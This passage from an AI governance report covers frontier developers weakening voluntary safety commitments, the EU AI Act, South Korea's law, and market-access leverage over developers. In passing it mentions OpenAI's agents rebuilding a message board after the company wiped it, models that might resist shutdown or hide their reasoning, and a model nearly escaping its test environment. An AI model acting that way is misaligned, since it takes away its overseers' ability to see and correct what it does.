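These studies assess what companies' documents contain, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Stelling and colleagues describe a case in which xAI did worse. It had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The company's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted those thresholds.

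Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That percentage excludes the 173 commitments that developers added.

Zhu then checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. For 64% of material changes, companies did not explain what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, they did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. They failed to identify changes that weakened commitments more often than changes that strengthened them (70% versus 52%). In one revision, Google DeepMind removed a reference to doubling the pace of progress from its threshold for automated AI research, and its announcement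 described the capability levels as "sharpened".

These percentages are less certain than they look. A Claude model did the first round of coding and other Claude models checked it, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded independently. The broad pattern held with a different model, though Zhu warns against reading it as proof that companies intended to conceal anything.

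### Scores for conduct and the Hiroshima reports

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring companies' conduct. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as adversarial testing, protection against theft and public reporting. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

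Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret defences would also get one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good security reasons for saying little. They blame the design of the commitments, since nobody had arranged to monitor them or required companies to report their progress.

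The Hiroshima Process has a reporting system. The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records a total of only 25 by 4 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, as did companies that are not frontier developers, such as the telecommunications group NTT.

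Drawing on these reports, the OECD (2025) described companies as developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, but its evidence was the companies' own accounts. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) also found that reporting had some value for participating companies. However, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), they found the responses high-level, uneven in scope and hard to compare or verify. Amazon's report is 23 pages long, while that of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, is 10.

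In May 2026, the OECD released a shorter questionnaire designed with small and medium-sized companies in mind (OECD 2026). *Unmitigated?* calls it an improvement but finds that it still does not ask companies which risks they face or which precaution addresses which risk. A frontier developer could therefore complete the form without mentioning biological weapons.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

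Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework, made the best-known reversal of a voluntary commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set levels of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

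In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the US federal level.
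- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer tying Anthropic to the mast. That metaphor undercuts the decision, because Odysseus had his crew tie him up knowing he would probably want to be free.

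Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances, though no model required such a review when the policy came out.

Critics focused on the loss of the one promise that could have stopped the company. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the old pledge as a promise to stop building tools that outstripped the company's ability to control them (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more generally that developers revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, competition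 pushes the others to follow.

Anthropic explained the main change openly and at length but was less open about the details. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 4 strengthened one. On the strict test, Anthropic did not identify 58 of the 86 in its account of the changes. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, but it did not for this revision, its largest.

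The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one developer achieves less if four others carry on. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a pledge to pause is useful only if the developer keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic met its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. It never broke the pledge, because it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop.

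That leaves states with very little to enforce. The United Kingdom and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, could not claim a clear breach, because the signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). California has the most legal power over the company, because its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. But the law lets them change a framework if they publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so changing the voluntary policy doesn't necessarily change the document that California enforces.

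A middle power could write the old pledge into the contract when its ministries buy access to Claude, though Anthropic might well decline. It could also impose a rule on every developer that sells in the country. If the obstacle is, as Anthropic says, that competitors would carry on training, such a rule would remove part of it, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry could serve as a draft. But a pause in training costs a company revenue everywhere, and few national markets are worth that much.

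### Promises that changed conduct or became law

Some voluntary commitments have had effects that are hard to dismiss. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons, though the evidence for that motive is the company's own account. Other developers adopted similar written policies, OpenAI within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. The language also spread to China, where a set of industry commitments closely resembles the Seoul text on adversarial testing and transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), even though only one Chinese company had signed at the summit.

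The voluntary commitments have succeeded most clearly in shaping legislation. GovAI describes the developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR proposed this kind of document, and Anthropic was the first to publish one. About two years later, the California law required large developers there to write, publish and follow one. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine under that law at $1 million per violation and note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Even so, officials can now demand compliance, which journalists could previously only ask about.

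However, the developer still writes the rules it must follow. Once a broken promise can lead to a fine, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. Zhu's figures show no such shift so far. The share of weakening changes was 78% in revisions completed before the California law took effect in January 2026 and 72% in those completed after. The share of changes that companies failed to identify rose from 60% to 67%. There were only three revisions before that date and five after, so neither difference means much.

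### Disclosure and costly safety measures

Most Seoul signatories published a document, but few companies could show that they protect their model weights, and the most explicit pledge to pause was dropped. This seems to suggest that publicity gets companies to disclose information but not to take expensive precautions. Part of the pattern comes from the method, however, because researchers who rely on public evidence will find more compliance with a duty to publish than with a duty to secure model weights.

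Companies' record on disclosure is also mixed. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, from the newsletter tairc, reports that the largest gaps concerned training data, computing power and what happens after release. Companies readily publish frameworks because frameworks reveal little. Listing their training data may expose them to lawsuits and help their rivals, and public attention has not been enough to make them do it.

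How easy a promise is to keep and to check therefore seems to matter more than whether it concerns disclosure or safety. Writing a framework takes little effort, and anyone can quickly see whether one exists. It takes an expert to notice that a company has removed the number from a threshold, and nobody outside the company can tell whether crossing the threshold would really halt a training run. A government whose only tool is publicity will probably get furthest by asking for specific items on fixed dates, such as a list of every changed commitment, which Zhu recommends requiring by law.

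The newest promises are even harder to police. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators lasting access to their work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI published a draft code the same month, under which its models must never resist shutdown, exceed their authority, adopt goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. A company can keep a promise to publish by publishing, but Microsoft's promise is about how its models behave, which developers cannot yet guarantee. During the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents built a new message board after the company had wiped the old one.

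## Binding law outside the United States and China

A company cannot rewrite a statute as it can its own safety policy. Several states that host no frontier developer now have AI statutes, but few of these place a duty on the company that trains the model. Schwab and colleagues provide the most careful count.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. They recorded each document's legal status separately from the force of its wording, so a "must" in a voluntary guideline did not count as law. On that basis, 85 provisions (22%) were binding and in force.

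Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The EU has 26, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8, and the other 21 are spread across other jurisdictions. These totals overstate how much law applies to developers. All twelve British provisions are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil's are in criminal, electoral and judicial rules, including one on how its courts use AI.

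Even fewer provisions on testing are binding. Sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which only six are binding. Two of the six set up institutions but don't require any testing. Of the other four, one has the European Commission check certain systems before sale, one requires audits of AI in Brazilian courts, and two, by the paper's count, apply to the company that built the model. Most of the 136 provisions accept self-assessment, and the great majority name a type of test without defining what result would count as a failure.

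The count gives trivial and severe provisions equal weight, and the researchers studied texts, not how authorities apply them. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. A Claude model proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher then checked each one against the original. The sample also leaves out some countries with new laws, such as Vietnam, whose AI law took effect on 1 March 2026.

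### Whom the EU's model rules cover

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

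Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The stricter duties apply by default, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

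Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to:

1. evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

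The first duty is the clearest case of a government outside the United States and China requiring a frontier developer to test. But the Act does not list the tests or require an outside tester. Article 55 does not specify how many days a developer has to report an incident, and it does not apply to models never placed on the EU market, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without having to give the Commission an evaluation.

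### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its safety chapter lists the main risks to assess, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control. Signatories must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each covered model, and report incidents by set deadlines. The Code is one of only two documents in Schwab and colleagues' sample that provide for human uplift testing, which measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

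Companies that had signed the Code by August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. SpaceXAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese frontier developer was among the early signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still requires it to test its systemic-risk models, reduce the risks, and show by some other means that it has done enough. Providers that sign may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not guarantee safety from prosecution. Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to make a code valid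 for the whole industry, so the Code's detailed requirements apply only to companies that accept them.

### The Commission's powers and fines

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can require access to the model, including its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No other evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined can act on its own findings.

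The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. This helps with detection, because a company cannot avoid punishment simply by withholding evidence. But if a company with €40 billion in turnover thought it had a one-in-five chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected fine would be €240 million, which could be less than the cost of delaying a major model. The formula also sets a low maximum fine for a young developer that spends billions on training but has little revenue.

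### Enforcement so far

The enforcement record is short, beginning with the Commission's requests for information in August 2026. Such requests are the mildest of its powers. A request does not accuse a company of anything, but a false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine. The Commission could hardly have imposed a fine within weeks, because it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

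Staffing may hold the Commission back more than procedure does. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Iradukunda describes the AI Office as under-resourced and warns that providers may end up leading the Code's implementation. The Office has sought outside help with five kinds of systemic risk, and METR has a contract to help it assess one of them, the risk of losing control of a model.

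The reported delays to the EU's AI Act mostly concern its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to The National Law Review, the Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the model duties and the start date of the Commission's powers in place. It also made supervision more centralised for some systems built on general-purpose models, so their providers report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

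### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that has placed binding duties on developers on its own initiative. Its Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as modelled on the EU's Act but less strict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that Korea, unlike the EU, does not ban any AI practices outright.

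The Act's "high-performance AI" category, which is based on the system itself, is the one that matters for frontier models. A separate category, "high-impact AI", depends on where people use a system, such as in drinking-water production, loan decisions or student assessment, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

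South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure. Under the final decree, according to Schwab and colleagues, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a sufficiently severe risk. The US International Trade Administration lists similar criteria and describes the last as a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) presents compute as the only criterion, but it draws on the ministry's notice of the draft decree. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed risky in the EU but exempt in South Korea. One trained with 2 × 10²⁶ could still be exempt in South Korea if its developer persuaded the ministry that it failed either of the other conditions.

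An operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a risk-management system and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Lower-level rules set out much of the detail. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy of the Act, a decree, notices and guidelines, in which the notices specify what companies must document and when they must file it. This makes the system easy to update but also lets the ministry weaken a duty without a vote in parliament.

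### Does Korea require developers to test?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They say in their abstract that none does, but later count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one of the two binding provisions that impose such a duty.

Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act allows the Ministry of Science and ICT to support voluntary certification, and asks companies only to make an effort to get certified. In the ministry's listing of the Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), the article's heading is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", whereas the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". *Korea's New AI Law*, published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, numbers the article differently but includes the wording: providers of high-impact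 AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". A company that tries to get certified and fails has arguably complied.

The drafters used this softer wording elsewhere. In a summary by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, businesses that provide high-impact AI "must" have a risk-management plan under Article 34, but under Article 35 they only "must endeavor" to assess a system's impact beforehand. The certification clause also applies to high-impact uses, so a frontier model is not covered merely because it is powerful.

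Article 32 of Korea's law, which sets out duties for high-performance AI, comes closer to requiring tests, since a developer could hardly assess whether a model can help with a cyberattack without testing it. But the article requires developers to assess risk without specifying how, so a company might try to comply with a written analysis alone. The ministry could close that gap by listing tests in a notice. Only the EU expressly requires developers to evaluate the model.

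### Reaching foreign companies from Seoul

The Korean Act applies to foreign systems that affect users or the market in Korea. A foreign company that has no office there and exceeds certain size thresholds must appoint a local representative to deal with the government. This gives the authorities someone to send demands to, although the representative may know very little about how the model was trained.

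The penalties under South Korea's AI Basic Act are tiny. *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, by FairNow, which sells compliance software, gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Under Article 43, the ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a representative or disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. If a frontier developer skipped its risk assessment, the ministry would therefore have to investigate and issue an order before it could impose a fine. The fine for ignoring that order would be less than a senior engineer's monthly pay.

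CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, asked for a six-to-twelve-month moratorium on enforcement. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, so it does not expect to impose even these fines before January 2027. It told Digital Today that it had kept obligations and sanctions to a minimum. A company may still comply to protect its relations with the Korean government rather than to avoid a fine.

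Critics of the Act want different changes. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, objects to using compute as a trigger and proposes authorising Korea's AI Safety Institute to evaluate systems already in use. This would shift attention from the compute used to train a model to what the model does, though only after release. Park criticises the ministry for using its rules to change whom the Act protects. The Act was originally meant to protect people affected by AI decisions, but the rules concentrate on "users", who include businesses that deploy AI. A developer may therefore have to protect a large company that has more control over the system than the developer does. The presidential AI council has already called for amendments.

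The Act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. When Schwab and colleagues finished their study, the ministry was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance systems. The notice might partly fill this gap.

### Japan relies on guidance

Japan passed an AI law, Law No. 53, in 2025. As Park explains, it promotes AI research and use, and relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them in binding law.

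That may understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In telecommunications, the expert said, the government screened suppliers on security grounds through guidance that did not name its target, but everyone knew whom it meant. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI works similarly. Suppliers must show that their systems passed tests before release, and must have the systems checked again after a major update.

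This gives Japan influence over companies that want government contracts or have long-standing relations with its ministries. An American developer that sells mainly to consumers through an app has less to lose by ignoring such guidance. The approach is also hard for other states to copy, because it depends on habits that took decades to form.

### Bills in Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile

Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted general AI laws that would impose duties on providers. These are the most demanding proposals outside the EU, but none has passed.

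- **Brazil:** The Senate has approved Bill 2338 of 2023, and the Chamber of Deputies is reviewing it. It would require providers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it leaves the reporting deadline to other authorities.
- **Kenya:** A Senate bill of February 2026 would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. At present Kenya has no binding law in any of the four areas.
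- **Nigeria:** A digital-economy bill of November 2025 would also introduce accredited auditors, and a minister would have to report every year on compliance. It has no duty to report serious incidents.
- **Chile:** A bill from 2024 contains four mandatory evaluation provisions. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

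Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, which had influenced the Korean drafters, expired when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's and Chile's bills have each passed one chamber. Brazil is the largest market of the four, so its bill is probably the one developers should watch. If these countries legislate, their authorities will, like the AI Office, have trouble finding enough people who can test a frontier model.

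### What these laws add to California's

California's Senate Bill 53 already requires the largest American developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to the California law to justify the effort. He expects the EU to back down once enforcement becomes burdensome, because a developer can enlist the US government.

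| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Korea's Framework Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million as well | Presumption above 10²⁵ | At least 10²⁶, plus two other conditions |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Assess and manage risks; report results to the ministry |
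| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; set periods under the Code | None in the Act |
| Authority's access | Receives reports; no power to test models | Can demand documents and test models | Can investigate breaches |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
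| Penalties available from | January 2026 | August 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |

Leicht has a good case on public disclosure. California law already makes large developers publish their frameworks and report on each new frontier model. Much of what the EU's Code requires goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The EU's main addition for the public is the summary of training data. California is stricter in some respects. It sets deadlines in the statute, prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of risk from models they use internally. That last duty covers models that the EU's Act may not cover because they never reach the EU market.

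A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which Schwab and colleagues cite, finds that neither law requires companies to report near misses or has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If five developers each saw a model nearly escape its test environment, neither law would require any of them to report it.

The EU adds much more on safety duties. California holds a company only to its own framework, which the company can weaken, while the EU requires it to reduce systemic risk whatever its framework says. The difference is smaller in practice because the Code lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the AI Office can challenge those criteria, and California has no comparable power. The Office can also inspect the model, and its maximum fine for a company with €40 billion in turnover is more than a thousand times California's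 maximum for a single violation.

Leicht calls the Code's safety chapter a "very effective implementation tool", but he doubts that the Commission has the political will to use those powers against a major American developer. This part of his objection is harder to answer. The early information requests demanded little of the companies, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if the Commission ordered one of them to withdraw a model. Leicht may be right about recalls but too pessimistic about inspections, which burden the company less and are easier for the Commission to defend.

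Korea's Act adds little to California's law for now, because its threshold is about the same and its fine is smaller. But it gives an authority outside the United States a legal right to see the results of a developer's risk management. That right could become useful if the ministry specifies tests and parliament raises the penalty.

Foreign AI laws would matter more if California's were no longer in force. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to use a clause in the budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate passed the bill without it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI framework, as Park records. If a federal law overrode state laws without replacing their safety rules, American developers' clearest binding duties would be under EU law, which Congress cannot repeal.

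## Conditions on market access, set by one state or by many

The EU's AI Act binds American and Chinese developers only because they want to sell in Europe. Any other state can also require developers to run certain tests or publish certain facts before their models enter its market. A developer can respond by changing what it does everywhere, which also benefits people in countries without the rule. It can instead comply in that market alone, with extra documents or a modified product, or it can leave the market.

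Countries with smaller markets have more reason to fear that a developer will leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies might abandon the United Kingdom if it demanded anything they were not already doing elsewhere. It also suggests that competition holds prices down, so users may capture most of the economic value of AI. If that is right, a developer's departure could hurt the country more than the developer, and the developer may not believe a government that threatens to shut it out.

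### The Brussels effect

People often use "Brussels effect" for any influence of EU law abroad. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates laws that explicitly apply outside the EU from standards that foreign companies and governments adopt for other reasons. If OpenAI tests a model because it sells it in Germany, it is obeying EU law. If it gives Brazilian users the same protection although Brazil has no such law, EU rules have spread through the company's own choice. This second effect is the one that matters here.

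The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* summarises. In her account, rules spread this way if the jurisdiction has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily move elsewhere. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different markets, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

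A state's leverage over a developer depends on how much profit the developer would lose by leaving its market. The EU has a larger market than any other middle power, but a country can have many users who pay very little. Some developers would lose almost nothing by leaving the EU. Several Chinese companies, for example, earn little in Europe because they let anyone download their models for free.

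The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers over general-purpose models, but its capacity to enforce the rules is less certain. *Global AI Governance*, an early comparison by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, put the office's budget at €46.5 million. The United Kingdom had earmarked €116 million for its own institute, which cannot issue binding orders to developers.

EU rules impose strict safety duties but require little public disclosure beyond what California requires, so if OpenAI publishes more about its models worldwide, the EU rules may be only part of the reason.

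A developer that sells a model in the EU also cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because its European customers stay where they are. This does not apply to models that developers use only internally.

There is little experience with the AI Act so far. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected large American technology companies to adopt EU standards voluntarily for the systems the Act calls "high-risk". It is too early to tell whether they were right, because the EU has since postponed the duties on those systems.

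Foreign legislatures have been slow to copy the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru has two AI laws but, according to analysts, too little oversight to make them work. Elsewhere, it finds similar frameworks under way only in Canada and Brazil. That count seems too low because it omits South Korea, which modelled its law on the EU's, although Canada's bill has lapsed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the evidence better fits a theory in which the Act is one approach among several and governments adjust their own rules as they learn from each other.

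Companies could still spread the rules to other countries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a global company complies with the strictest regime and then lobbies other governments to match it, because its spending on compliance has become a barrier to competitors. A developer that has already paid for European tests would have a reason to support the same tests in Japan.

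### Paperwork, models and the GDPR

The usual example of a successful Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) credit the law with influencing companies' privacy policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. They report that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market.

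Joel Christoph, who writes on AI policy, doubts that AI companies will apply European rules worldwide as companies did with the GDPR. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the GDPR made companies rebuild their systems for collecting, processing and storing personal data, after which they had no economic reason to run a weaker system for everyone else. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers the full risk assessment and others the legal minimum. A second set of documents costs little compared with building the model.

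Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules about reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda goes further, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice already apply to the model throughout, and that signatories will treat the Code as their global baseline because customising a model for each market would cost too much. Leicht is generally sceptical about regulating developers from abroad, but he too thinks it infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for one market. He therefore regards a condition of entry to a vital market as, in effect, a rule about development.

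The dispute looks different when each duty is considered separately, because a developer can confine some duties to one country much more easily than others. The assessments below follow from how developers build and sell models. No study has measured the costs of each duty separately.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | No; anyone can read it |
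| Send a confidential report to the regulator | Yes, at little cost |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Only in part; the company learns the result for every market but can withhold it elsewhere |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Screen inputs and outputs with filters | Often; the company can switch filters on by location |
| Protect the model's weights against theft | Hardly; a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere |
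| Finish testing before release | Yes, by releasing the model elsewhere first |

Christoph is therefore right about confidential reports, and Iradukunda is right about security and training. Filters are a problem for her argument, because developers rely on them to stop models from helping with biological weapons and can run them separately from the model. A company may use the same filters everywhere to avoid bad press, but varying them by country would not cost so much that it had to.

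Timing is an even bigger loophole. If Japan admits only tested models, a developer can launch in the United States in March, do the tests over the summer and enter Japan in September. Japanese users are better protected, but an agent that breaks out in March could still attack a Japanese company. Japan could close the loophole by refusing any model that customers anywhere had used before the tests were complete. Such a rule would regulate conduct abroad much more directly, and the developer's home government would probably object.

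Even confidential safety reports can be written for regulators in more than one country. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, imagines a compliance team preparing its company's first safety report under the Code. The team can write the report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators in other countries can also interpret and accept. A standard format would make the second option cheaper. Schwab and colleagues also cite Christoph's warning that companies without guidance build compliance systems on their own interpretations, and that these systems become expensive to unify later. Regulators who want a common format would therefore benefit from agreeing on one soon.

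The GDPR is a mixed precedent. Hacker and colleagues point out that it long fell short of its promise because authorities did not enforce it enough against large technology companies. Its spread shows that companies will copy a European policy worldwide, but it is much weaker evidence of how faithfully they follow it.

Leicht doubts that regulators could repeat even that success. In his view, rules that use a consumer market to influence foreign companies work best the first time. Officials negotiate them quietly, companies build their systems around them, and by the time politicians object, undoing them would be expensive. The GDPR had that advantage, but AI regulation attracts attention from heads of government before companies have built anything around it. His argument seems right for demanding new rules, but less so for the Code, which most of the leading American developers have already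 signed. The think tank interface expects most providers to follow the Code because other ways of complying may bring closer scrutiny.

### Four markets and one developer

An example with invented figures shows which members a coalition of markets needs. A developer earns annual profits of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1 in markets A, B, C and D. Full compliance with a safety rule would cost it 5 a year, however many markets apply the rule. Any market that applies the rule will exclude the developer for not complying, and the developer cares only about profit.

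| Markets applying the rule | Profit at stake | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | Leaves |
| A, B, C and D | 7.5 | Complies |
| B, C and D | 4.5 | Leaves |
| A, C and D | 5.5 | Complies |
| A, B and D | 6 | Complies |
| A, B and C | 6.5 | Complies |

The four markets can secure compliance together, but none can do so alone. If any one of B, C or D drops out, the remaining three can still secure compliance, but if A drops out, they cannot. A can therefore demand more say over the content of the rule, and a developer that wants to break the coalition needs to persuade only A's government.

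The example works only if one set of tests satisfies all four markets. Suppose each market also wanted its own version of the tests, each adding 1 to the developer's costs. Serving all four would then cost 9 and earn 7.5, and dropping one or two markets would not reduce the loss. The developer would leave all four, even though the governments' requirements differed only slightly.

Now suppose the developer can file plausible documents, at a cost of 0.5 a year, without changing the model. If nobody can tell this from full compliance, the developer keeps a profit of 7 instead of 2.5. Even D, the smallest market, can get these documents on its own, because the developer earns a profit of 1 there and the documents cost only 0.5. But no coalition, however large, can get real compliance, because the developer always earns more by pretending.

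Inspection can make complying the better choice for the developer. If all four markets exclude the developer for a year when inspectors catch it pretending to comply, it does better by complying once the chance of being caught exceeds 60%. Pretending saves it 4.5 but risks 7.5, and 4.5 divided by 7.5 is 0.6. If the four markets were twice as large, a 30% chance would be enough. A bigger coalition can therefore rely on weaker inspection, though it still needs some.

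Real developers would also consider that if they left a market, competitors that stayed would take their customers, so they may lose more than their current profit there. But a developer that complies with the rules of four markets may worry that a fifth state will impose different requirements next year.

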